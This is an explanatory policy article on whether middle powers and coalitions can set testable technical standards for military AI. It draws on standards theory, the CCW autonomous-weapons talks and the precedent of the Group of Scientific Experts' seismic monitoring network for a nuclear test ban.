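# How smaller states and coalitions set technology standards for military AI: precedents and limits

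## What a technical standard for military AI is, and who could set one

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and the ministries that equip them. A technical standard for military AI is a written specification, test method, threshold or procedure precise enough to check a system against. Governments have agreed on many principles for military AI but very few tests. Small and middle-sized states have helped to write technical rules for other weapons and security technologies, sometimes without waiting for the large powers, but it is an open question whether they could do the same for military AI.

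Military AI includes much besides autonomous weapons, although news coverage often treats the two as the same thing. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also counts planning tools that suggest courses of action to a commander, software that searches satellite images for threats, models that predict when equipment will need repair, simulated opponents for training, and office work such as recruitment. Personnel sometimes start using AI tools before anyone has decided to buy them. Tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel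 took up public chatbots on their own initiative, which led to the development of a version cut off from the internet, according to *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), UNIDIR's account of what speakers told its conference in March 2025.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI as a whole, rather than weapons alone, only in December 2024, after initiatives outside the UN had broadened the debate. One was the series of REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands began in 2023. States still disagree about what counts as "military". Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that soldiers in some countries guard borders and help the police, while in others they only fight wars. A standard for "military" systems could therefore cover a border camera in one country but not an identical camera in a neighbouring one. "AI" is also a broad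 category, which includes both optimisation algorithms that have run reliably for decades and language models whose output is probabilistic. Any workable standard will therefore probably be narrow, and there will have to be many of them.

### Principle, norm, law and technical standard

Suppose an army buys target-recognition software that examines drone video, marks the vehicles it classifies as military and shows them to an operator. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, reportedly began similarly, with a commercial image-recognition algorithm that was easy to find online.

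A principle for this system would be a statement such as "humans remain responsible for the use of force". Nearly any government can sign that because it doesn't specify what the humans have to do. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, such as expecting an operator to look at the picture before anyone fires. Armed forces can follow such a norm for years without agreeing on whether a two-second look is enough.

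The law of armed conflict is binding and requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. A state or commander who ignores these duties may be held accountable. But no treaty sets an acceptable error rate for identifying targets, so a judge would examine what the commander knew and did.

A technical standard would be longer and duller. With figures made up purely for illustration, it might require:

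- a test set of 10,000 aerial images that the developer has never seen, 4,000 of them showing civilian vehicles;
- an error rate of at most 0.5% on the civilian vehicles (20 of the 4,000 classed as military), with at least 95% of the military ones found;
- operating conditions of daylight, dry open terrain and a drone below 3,000 metres, with a new test before any use outside them;
- a record of the software version, the image, the system's score and the operator's decision, which the army keeps for five years.

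Nobody has settled what the real figures should be. Afina and Mannsperger list the sufficient threshold of reliability among the questions that the 2025 conference left to its successor. Choosing the figures is also difficult because the same error rates produce different results in different conditions. If the system scans 10,000 civilian vehicles and 100 military ones, at the limits above it would flag 50 civilian vehicles and 95 military ones, so about a third of its alerts would be wrong. With the same number of civilian vehicles but only 10 military ones, it would give 50 false alerts and 9 or 10 true ones, so about five in six would be wrong. The drafters would have to decide which of those situations the test imitates.

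Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that meets the criteria for a desert may fail in snow, and allies who share models and training data also pass on this limitation. New data can also change how a system performs, so last year's test result may no longer be accurate for the software in use.

A standard also has to specify what to test. Afina and Mannsperger distinguish three kinds of testing. Reliability testing checks whether the system performs as its maker claims, robustness testing checks whether it copes with inputs unlike its training data, such as smoke or an unfamiliar truck, and security testing checks whether it holds up when an enemy tries to fool it. These need different methods and experts. The made-up standard above covers only reliability, so a system could pass it and still mistake a painted decoy for a tank.

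Their report also separates "responsible AI", the requirements a system and its users should meet, from "AI assurance", the work of measuring whether they do. Without measurement, nobody can verify that declared requirements are being met. The requirements also have to be sound, because an assessor can competently test a system against a harmful specification. Much of the discussion of responsible military AI has been about requirements rather than measurement, which is why two governments can sign the same text and build quite different systems.

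In practice, principles, norms, laws and standards overlap. A law can refer to a standard, and a ministry can write one into a contract, which makes a voluntary standard a condition of sale. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect governance to develop from core principles to voluntary norms, with "more technical instruments as required", such as protocols for testing. That order is sensible for diplomats, but the technical instruments, which are the part that can be checked, come last. A ministry buying a system next year does not have to wait for them.

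The official definition of a standard differs a little from the one used here. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics" for repeated use. That definition would include guidelines with nothing measurable in them but might exclude a ministry's own acceptance test. The definition used here requires that an outsider can check compliance, because that matters for whether states can hold one another to a standard. The acceptance test is therefore a technical standard here, and the loose guideline is closer to a norm.

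### Who could write one

Several kinds of body could do the job, with very different powers:

- Defence ministries write requirements into tenders and can refuse a system that fails its tests.
- Alliances agree on common specifications that members apply at home; NATO, which already has principles for AI, calls its versions STANAGs (standardization agreements).
- UN forums can produce treaties, resolutions and voluntary guidelines, with most of the world's states in the room.
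- Civil standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, publish standards that anyone may adopt and nobody has to.
- Companies choose what to measure before a sale and what to disclose, and their habits can become the standard by default.

Ministries can set standards most directly. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) observe in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that procurement requirements are not laws, but developers must meet them to win military contracts. Their example is the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing. A ministry can also control how a system is used through operating procedures, logbooks and rules of engagement. These can include limits precise enough to check, such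 as confining an autonomous system to a marked area or requiring a human check-in after a set time.

Many ministries lack people who can check a developer's claims. Afina and Mannsperger report that the organisations that buy and oversee AI systems often cannot do this themselves. They draw partly on a speaker from Advai, a British company that tests AI systems and helped to fund the conference. Advai has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, and the problem probably affects small states most because they have fewer specialists.

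The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems sold or used in the Union, but it does not set a standard for military AI because it excludes systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled on that wording in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. The Act's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion of military and defence uses on the EU treaty article that reserves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The exemption remained when the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, as the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* confirms. Because the exemption covers only systems sold or used exclusively for these purposes, if a firm sells the same image-recognition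 software to a port authority and to an army, the civilian sale remains within the Act's scope.

### The consensus rule

Many UN disarmament forums work by consensus, so any single participant can block a decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus". The Netherlands chaired the group and drafted the text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries had said by September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft.

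The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, although Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign coalition's count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the matter.

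*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. Løvold plainly sides with the treaty's supporters and describes meetings behind closed doors, so some of the detail is hard to confirm. JURIST reports the same outcome, which was two more years of expert work, with the choice between a binding and a non-binding text postponed until the drafting ends. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward".

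Standards bodies and the UN use "consensus" to mean different things. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement, with no sustained objection on a matter of substance from "any important part of the concerned interests", and adds that it "need not imply unanimity". In UN practice, the chair proposes a text and declares it approved if nobody formally objects, as Hill (2015) explained in *Paragraph on "Consensus"*, a post to a mailing list about internet governance. A single objector can therefore block a UN text, whereas a standards committee must try to reconcile the objection but may then go ahead. Large powers still have some protection in a standards committee, because members can dispute who counts as an "important part".

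A blocked majority can accept the weaker text or pursue the issue elsewhere. One option is the UN General Assembly, which takes votes. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference ended, 163 countries voted there for a resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such resolutions do not bind anyone to a treaty. Another option is a coalition of the willing, a group of states that acts together on a shared rule without waiting for universal agreement. States outside the coalition are not bound by its rule, and they may be the ones with the largest arsenals.

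The Geneva dispute was about law, but states can set a technical standard without a treaty conference. Two armies that want to share a target-recognition system need a common test for it, regardless of Russia's position on the word "negotiate". But Persi Paoli and Afina remark that states harmonise their internal military rules only as far as this brings military advantage, for example within an alliance. A coalition that offers no such advantage may find few states willing to adopt its test, even if the test is well drafted.

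### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the usual criteria mix material and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and a government's own description of itself. A state can score high on one and low on another. Writers on AI policy often use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues don't require wealth, because that would exclude countries such as Kenya and Nigeria that are drafting demanding rules. They define an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most capable models but can still affect how others use them through its market, regional influence or regulation. They treat France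 and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though outside estimates put the computing power used below the cut-off for a frontier model.

That definition suits civilian AI better than military AI. Under it, France is a middle power, despite having nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. For military standards, the more useful test is whether a state has enough military or market power to impose a rule alone. As the terms are used here, neither middle powers nor small states do, and small states have less of both kinds of power. The line between the two groups is blurry, so naming the states is safer than relying on the label. The seven states that led the push in Geneva included Brazil, which has more than 200 million people and its own arms industry, and Panama, which has no army.

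## Why some national standards are adopted abroad

A state that cannot impose a rule on others can still write one that they adopt. Scholars explain this in several ways, mostly by drawing on studies of trade and regulation rather than weapons. Anu Bradford points to large markets, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli to well-organised national standards systems, and Peter Haas to networks of experts. Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone except the great powers has much influence on the outcome. These theories lead to quite different predictions for defence.

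### Large markets and the Brussels effect

Firms outside Europe often follow European Union rules that no treaty requires them to follow. Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). An exporter that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and if one production line is cheaper than two, it will build everything to those rules. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the de facto effect. Having paid for the change, the firm may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on local competitors, which Bradford calls the de jure effect. She argues that the de facto effect often happens without the de jure effect.

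She gives five conditions, all of which have to hold. Weapons meet some of them and not others.

The importing market has to account for a large share of the exporter's sales. The EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold many there, adapted. Similarly, a small country's defence ministry is a minor customer for a large American contractor but may be a local drone start-up's biggest. Purchasing therefore gives even a small state some leverage, mainly over small firms, and several ministries that place a joint order have more.

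The jurisdiction also needs regulators who can write detailed rules and shut out firms that break them. Bradford describes the EU's capacity as "most limited" in areas such as foreign and security policy, where member states have kept much of the authority. *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that the EU has few formal powers over defence, although its European Defence Fund pays for military research. National ministries can reject weapons, but many lack the specialists to assess them.

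The next factor is a preference for strict rules. In consumer markets, producers tend to follow the strictest rule because a product that meets it is usually legal everywhere else. A toy made without a banned plastic softener can be sold in both Belgium and Ohio. But a lenient army may want the function that a strict one forbids. Some buyers, for example, consider a drone worse if it has to wait for an operator's approval before every strike. The strict army also gets its equipment later or gets less capable equipment, and its rivals may not accept the same delays or limits.

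Under Bradford's theory, the rules must also target something that cannot leave the jurisdiction. Consumers stay in Europe when rules tighten, whereas a European tax on financial transactions could push trading to other centres. Armies cannot leave either, so requirements in their purchase contracts meet this condition. Limits on what a country's own firms may develop meet it much less well, because a software company can move its engineers abroad.

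Finally, making different versions for different markets has to be impractical or too expensive. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that this condition explains the most in the theory. The obstacle can be legal (two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another), technical (a firm cannot easily separate its data services by country) or economic (long production runs are cheaper). Weapons makers often build to the customer's order, so a firm can add a logging function for the Dutch and leave it out for the next buyer. For software, the cost of separate versions depends on the requirement. Switching off a feature for one customer costs almost nothing, but retraining the model is expensive. A rule about training data would therefore probably spread further than a rule about what appears on the operator's screen.

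On this theory, standards for finished weapons would rarely spread through the market alone. Standards for parts that armies share with civilian customers, such as image-recognition software, are more likely to spread this way because the EU regulates the civilian sale of those parts.

### Well-organised countries in international bodies

Büthe and Mattli's (2010) explanation is more encouraging for smaller states because it does not depend on a large market. Their *Standards for global markets* studies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. Technical experts, most of them from industry, draft these standards in small working groups. They settle the scope first and the details later, and no one can reopen a finished stage unless the members reject the whole draft. By the time the national bodies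 vote, with one vote each, there is little left to change. An objection also needs a technical reason, and it loses credibility if other firms from the same country disagree with it.

A country therefore does well if its firms hear of a proposal early and present a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body, which passes news from ISO to firms and their views back to ISO. The United States has several hundred competing bodies. Many of them earn part of their income by selling their own standards, and they share news about ISO only with their members.

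Büthe and Mattli tested the idea by surveying standards managers and experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002. The 1,385 responses came from five industries, including chemicals and medical devices. Large majorities of both Americans and Europeans expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level. But 93% of the Europeans who answered thought standards should be developed primarily at that level, compared with 52% of the Americans. American firms were also more likely than European firms to report that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practice.

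Neither of the main rival theories predicts that gap. If economic power decided the outcome, the United States and Europe should have fared about equally, because their economies had similar weight. If engineers were searching for the best technical solution, firms on one side should not have fared worse than firms on the other. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli reported the opposite pattern for financial reporting rules, where American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail. This is good support for the theory, because the side with the better-organised institutions tended to prevail in both cases.

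The survey only compares rich countries with one another, though, so its result is encouraging for Sweden but is only weak evidence about Kenya. Taking part requires travel money and engineers' time, and Büthe and Mattli expect developing countries to play a much smaller role.

For military AI, the theory implies that a small state could shape a civil standard that armies later use, if its ministry, companies and standards body agree on a position before drafting starts. Secrecy would make this harder than it is for medical devices, because an objection needs a technical reason, and classification rules may stop an officer from revealing the test results that supply it.

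### Drezner's objection

Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks small states affect the course of negotiations but not the outcome. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), based on his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argued that agreement among the great powers is "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. By great powers he meant governments that regulate very large markets, which at that time were the United States and the EU. China's market is now large enough that it would count too.

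When these governments agree, they can set a rule in a small group and press other countries to follow it, as they did with financial standards after the crises of the 1990s. When they disagree, each promotes its own rule, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified crops. They never settled their differences, and other countries split between the two sets of rules. Governments may also produce what Drezner calls "sham standards". Kal Raustiala, in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), described these as too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect.

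Whether the great powers agree on a standard depends largely on how much disruption the change would cause at home. Drezner expects the least agreement in long-established sectors where firms and workers cannot easily switch to other work. Much of the arms industry probably fits that description. Military AI is newer, so there may be fewer existing systems to protect from new standards, but the number will grow as armies buy more.

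Drezner thinks small states gain little from being able to block a decision in a UN body, because the large powers take the matter elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union looked like an awkward place to govern the internet, the United States and the EU turned to a private organisation, ICANN. Drezner discusses a possible counterexample, the public health exception to the international rules on medicine patents that campaigners appeared to win in 2001. He argues that the United States and the EU then narrowed the exception, partly through American trade agreements with stricter terms.

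Bradford disagrees with him, arguing that even when the great powers quarrel, firms can still converge on the stricter rule if her five conditions hold. Weapons don't meet all five, so her argument is weaker for defence than for food safety or privacy. Büthe and Mattli's survey isn't a full answer either, because it shows that organisation matters between economies of similar size, not that a small, well-organised state can beat a large one.

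Drezner's claim, however, is about global rules. He wrote that without the great powers, regulatory coordination "will be incomplete". Incomplete coordination may be good enough for five allies who want only a common test for their drones, though it would be much less adequate for a limit on autonomous weapons.

### Expert communities

Governments of any size sometimes don't know what they want, and turn to specialists for help. The political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. They may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of judging whether a claim is valid, and a practical aim.

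Networks of experts gain influence when officials face a problem they don't understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, and ask for advice. The experts' interpretation then shapes what the officials think is in their country's interest. This influence can last if members of the network gain positions in ministries and international secretariats. When officials in several countries listen to the same network, their policies may converge without any country forcing the others.

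*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) reviews the cases that Haas and others collected. In one, trade specialists persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks, then lost influence once the governments were convinced. Emanuel Adler studied the case closest to military AI, that of the American arms control experts whose ideas led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. This case is only modestly encouraging for small states, because the experts had access to a superpower's government. Haas also conceded that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice.

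Cross hypothesizes that the more cohesive a community of experts is, the more influence it has. She adds that experts lose authority if their policy goals come from something other than their expertise. This could be a serious problem for military AI, because many of the people who know a system best work for the company selling it.

Experts should then have the most influence on test methods, because few defence ministries have a settled view on them, and the least where commanders have already decided that a system gives them an advantage. A small country may find it easier to build a laboratory whose methods others trust than to become a large market.

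### Coordination and restraint

How easily a standard spreads also depends on what it requires of the states that adopt it. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* distinguishes standards that solve a coordination problem from those that address a prisoner's dilemma.

In a coordination problem, each state gains by matching its partners. Two armies with incompatible radio formats cannot talk to each other, and once they share a format, neither has a reason to leave it. They may argue bitterly about whose format to use, because one of them will have to replace its radios, but nobody needs to enforce the choice.

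A restraint problem is harder to solve, because each state gains by breaking the rule while the others follow it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed.

A single standard can involve both coordination and restraint. A standard for target-recognition software might set a common file format for the operator's log, which is a coordination problem. It might also limit how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, which becomes a restraint problem if the limit keeps a useful system out of service.

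Suppose five allies are considering a common format for recording tests of their AI systems. The figures here are made up for illustration. Adopting the format costs an ally 3 million euros a year, but saves it 2 million a year for every other adopter, because it can use their results instead of repeating the tests. With *n* adopters, each one's net gain per year, in millions of euros, is 2 × (*n* − 1) − 3. An ally that doesn't adopt the format has a net gain of zero.

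| Allies that adopt | Net gain for each adopter | Gain for each ally outside (test format) | Gain for each ally outside (safety test, explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – | – |

If only one ally adopts the standard, it loses 3 million a year. If two adopt it, each loses 1 million and would rather quit. With three, each gains 1 million and would give that up by leaving, so adoption sustains itself. A fourth ally then gains 3 million by joining, and a fifth 5 million.

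The difficulty is getting three allies to adopt the standard. A third ally would gain by joining the first two, but the first two lose money until it does. If nobody is confident that others will follow, all five can go without the standard for years, although each would be 5 million better off if they all adopted it. The threshold also depends on the cost. At 5 million a year instead of 3 million, three adopters would each lose 1 million, so the allies would need four. A coalition that can cut the cost of joining, perhaps by sharing test equipment, needs fewer members to get started.

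Now suppose the standard instead requires each ally that adopts it to hold back new armed drones until they pass a long safety test. The delay again costs the ally 3 million a year. Its safer drones cause fewer accidents around allied troops, which is worth 2 million a year to each of the other four allies. This time they get that benefit whether or not they test their own drones.

If all five comply, each is still 5 million ahead. But an ally that drops out stops paying its own 3 million and keeps the full 8 million that the other four provide. The remaining four then gain 3 million each, and any of them could have 6 million by leaving. With three left, each gains 1 million by staying or 4 million by leaving. With two left, each loses 1 million by staying or gains 2 million by leaving. The last ally quits too, rather than lose 3 million alone, so all five end up at zero even though each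 made the sensible choice at every step.

The allies could prevent this by tying the benefit to compliance, for instance by admitting only countries with tested drones to joint operations. A penalty of more than 3 million a year would also work. Allies who deal with one another every year might manage with less, because a country that cheats now may find its partners less helpful later. All of these remedies require some way of knowing who complies. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list verifiability, adoptability and enforceability among the conditions that help a norm spread. They name secrecy as an obstacle to checking military AI, though not an insurmountable one. Norway and the United Kingdom, for example, worked on how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon.

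The stakes are higher with rivals, since a rival that ignores the rule may gain an advantage in war. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made this point at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries (Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed the summit's declaration, and the United States and China did not.

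Brekelmans's description fits a limit on weapons well, but it fits the declaration's calls for robust testing and operator training less well. A targeting system that fails in smoke endangers the army using it, so that army has reason to test it whatever Russia or China does.

### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every precedent:

- Did states gain by matching one another, or could they gain by breaking the rule while others kept it?
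- How many adopters did it take before joining paid for itself, and who bore the cost until then?
- What did the smaller states have that others needed, such as a market, a laboratory, data or territory?
- Did they join the drafting early and with one position?
- Did specialists from different countries already share a method, and who employed them?
- Could an outsider check compliance?
- Which great powers stayed out, and did the standard do its job without them?

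## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests: Sweden, Norway and the Group of Scientific Experts

Between 1976 and 1996, seismologists from more than 50 countries worked out how governments could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions. They met in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. By the time the Geneva disarmament conference began negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests in 1994, the Group had agreed on station requirements, data formats and procedures, and had tried them in two global trials. Much of this work went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The monitoring system now operates, but the treaty has never entered into force.

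### Sweden's proposal

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963. They left out underground tests because nobody could yet verify a ban on them. The Geneva disarmament conference occasionally invited seismologists to discuss verification. After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete. Console, an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts, recalled in the lecture *The GSE Story* (2025) that they wanted a continuing group with a mandate from governments.

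Sweden submitted two working papers on 26 March 1976, one of which included an example of a worldwide station network. A month later, it formally proposed the Group of Scientific Experts. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) contains the group's modest terms of reference. The experts would specify a network of existing and planned stations, the data each should report, the communication links and the procedures at the data centres. They would not judge whether the system was good enough to verify a test ban, and a government could take part without accepting that it was.

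This restriction made it easier for sceptical governments to join. At the same meeting, the British delegate said that explosions below a magnitude of a little over 4 were almost impossible to tell from earthquakes. In some circumstances, a 50-kiloton explosion, about three times as large as the Hiroshima bomb, might go unidentified. Britain therefore thought that national seismic networks could not verify a full ban, but it welcomed the Swedish proposal, which Canada and the Netherlands also supported.

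The conference created the Group on 22 July 1976. Experts from 16 countries, including the United States, came to the first session that August. Soviet experts were absent but joined within about a year. Norway was only an observer at the conference, but Sweden's terms allowed non-members to take part in the Group.

### How to recognise an explosion

A monitoring system first has to pick out signals from the constant ground shaking caused by wind, ocean waves and traffic, which makes weak signals easy to miss. An array, a group of seismometers spread over an area, makes them easier to find. A computer shifts the recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up on all of them, then adds them together. With *n* sensors, the signal becomes *n* times as large, while random noise grows only by about √*n*. An array of 25 sensors can therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio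 up to fivefold, though by less where neighbouring sensors pick up the same noise.

The next step is to locate the source. Earthquakes and explosions send out several kinds of waves at different speeds, so the gap between their arrivals shows how far away the source is. If the fastest wave travels at roughly 8 kilometres per second and a slower one at 3.5, they take 125 and about 286 seconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, a gap of about 161 seconds. The distance places the source somewhere on a circle around the station, and it generally takes three such circles to fix a point. An array can also measure a wave's direction from the order in which it reaches the sensors, so one array can locate a source by itself.

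A global network also needs a way to tell which signals came from the same event. During the Group's second test, stations reported about 1,500 signals a day. The usual method was to start with a trial location and search for signals that fitted it. In 1989, Frode Ringdal and Tormod Kværna developed a simpler method at NORSAR, Norway's seismic research institute, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The new method uses a grid of points on the map (2,562 in the global version). For each point, software calculates when a wave from there would reach each station and checks which stations reported a signal at the right time. If enough of them did, it declares an event.

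Explosions are hardest to tell apart from earthquakes when the event is small. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. If their initial waves are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces stronger slow waves along the earth's surface than an explosion does, so seismologists compare the strength of the initial and surface waves. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill. But the surface waves of a small event may be too weak to detect above the background noise, and its depth is often uncertain. A country could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity.

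### Common rules for stations and data

In its first report, in 1978, the Group proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would supply two levels of data. For every signal, a station would promptly report Level I data, a short list of measurements such as arrival time, amplitude and period. These would travel over the World Meteorological Organization's telex-based network, which in many remote places was the only practical way to send data quickly. Level II data consisted mainly of the recordings (waveforms), which were many times larger, so stations would send them only on request.

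The rules became more detailed. In their third report to the renamed Conference on Disarmament (1984), the experts wanted every station to record continuously in digital form. They recommended an international seismological association's instructions for measuring amplitudes and periods, and annexed a preliminary operations manual for the data centres that would combine the stations' reports into bulletins of events. They admitted that progress towards standard equipment had been slow and that the southern hemisphere still had too few good stations.

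Choices of method that seemed minor could change the results. Seismologists usually averaged an event's magnitude over the stations that had detected it. This overstated the size of small events because it left out the stations that had recorded nothing. In 1976 Ringdal published a statistical correction that cut the estimated number of events above magnitude 4 to about a tenth of the earlier figure, leaving far fewer earthquakes to distinguish from explosions. The treaty's data centre in Vienna now uses this correction as standard.

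North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that every report, format and procedure needed unanimous agreement. The same rule has delayed the talks on autonomous weapons. It probably hindered the Group less because the Group mostly dealt with coordination problems, and accepting a common data format did not oblige a country to stop nuclear testing.

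The need for unanimity still slowed the work. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps. In March 1986, the Group reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that some delegations considered its work inseparable from progress on a treaty, while others thought such questions lay outside its technical responsibilities. That July, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador called for much wider use of digital waveforms, which had been contentious until then. The Group published a new design based on them in 1989.

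### Three global tests

Ringdal and his co-authors give the following figures for the three tests.

| Test | Dates | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Measurements and segments of waveforms | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
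| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries, 133 stations by the end | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | Arlington |

The Group of Scientific Experts relied mainly on natural earthquakes for its tests. Earthquakes happen every day, so the experts could practise for years without a nuclear explosion and without revealing much about anyone's weapons. Military AI has no comparable supply of shared, harmless test data.

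The first test showed that the meteorological network could reliably carry basic measurements in many parts of the world, and that stations needed better equipment and more uniform practices.

The second test was much more demanding, and the Group's preliminary results, sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), list many faults. Roughly 20% of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and the data centres left more than half of the signals unmatched to any event. The final bulletins generally came out a day or two behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were at least 15 days late. The meteorological network handled large files poorly. About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so the bulletins included many European quarry blasts, while coverage of Africa and South America was sparse.

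The four data centres also disagreed with one another. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, although they exchanged their results daily.

The Group therefore used a single centre for the third test. It planned for about 50 primary stations, which would send their recordings continuously, and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, which would supply recordings on request to improve estimates of where events occurred. In March 1996, the centre began matching signals with a global version of NORSAR's grid method, which replaced its earlier software.

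In NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), Ringdal reviewed the first year. Recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and new participants often needed money or technical help from others. Different kinds of instruments could work together only if they met minimum standards for function, data format and calibration. The data centre also needed spare equipment. North and Stead record a database failure in May 1995 that left a week without bulletins, the only gap in five years. In 2000, analysts still rejected about half of the events the software proposed and had to add roughly a tenth of the events in the final bulletins themselves.

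Seismologists measured the network's performance from January 1995 to June 1996 by comparing its bulletins with other earthquake catalogues. They calculated the magnitude at which the network detected 90% of events:

- about 3.5 or better in north-west Europe and parts of North America, Central Asia and Australia;
- around 4.0 in most of the rest of the northern hemisphere;
- 4.2 or better in most of South America and in northern and equatorial Africa;
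- between 4.2 and 4.6 elsewhere, with the worst figures in remote southern oceans.

For comparison, a Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan in December 1988 registered magnitude 4.1 at one Norwegian array. The network could therefore detect small explosions over much of the world, although an explosion of the same size in softer rock or a large cavity would produce a weaker signal.

Location estimates were less satisfactory. For events of magnitude 4 to 4.5, the area of uncertainty averaged about 8,000 square kilometres worldwide, equivalent to a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres. The goal was 1,000 square kilometres, which later became the treaty's limit on the area inspectors may search.

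### Nordic leadership and American money

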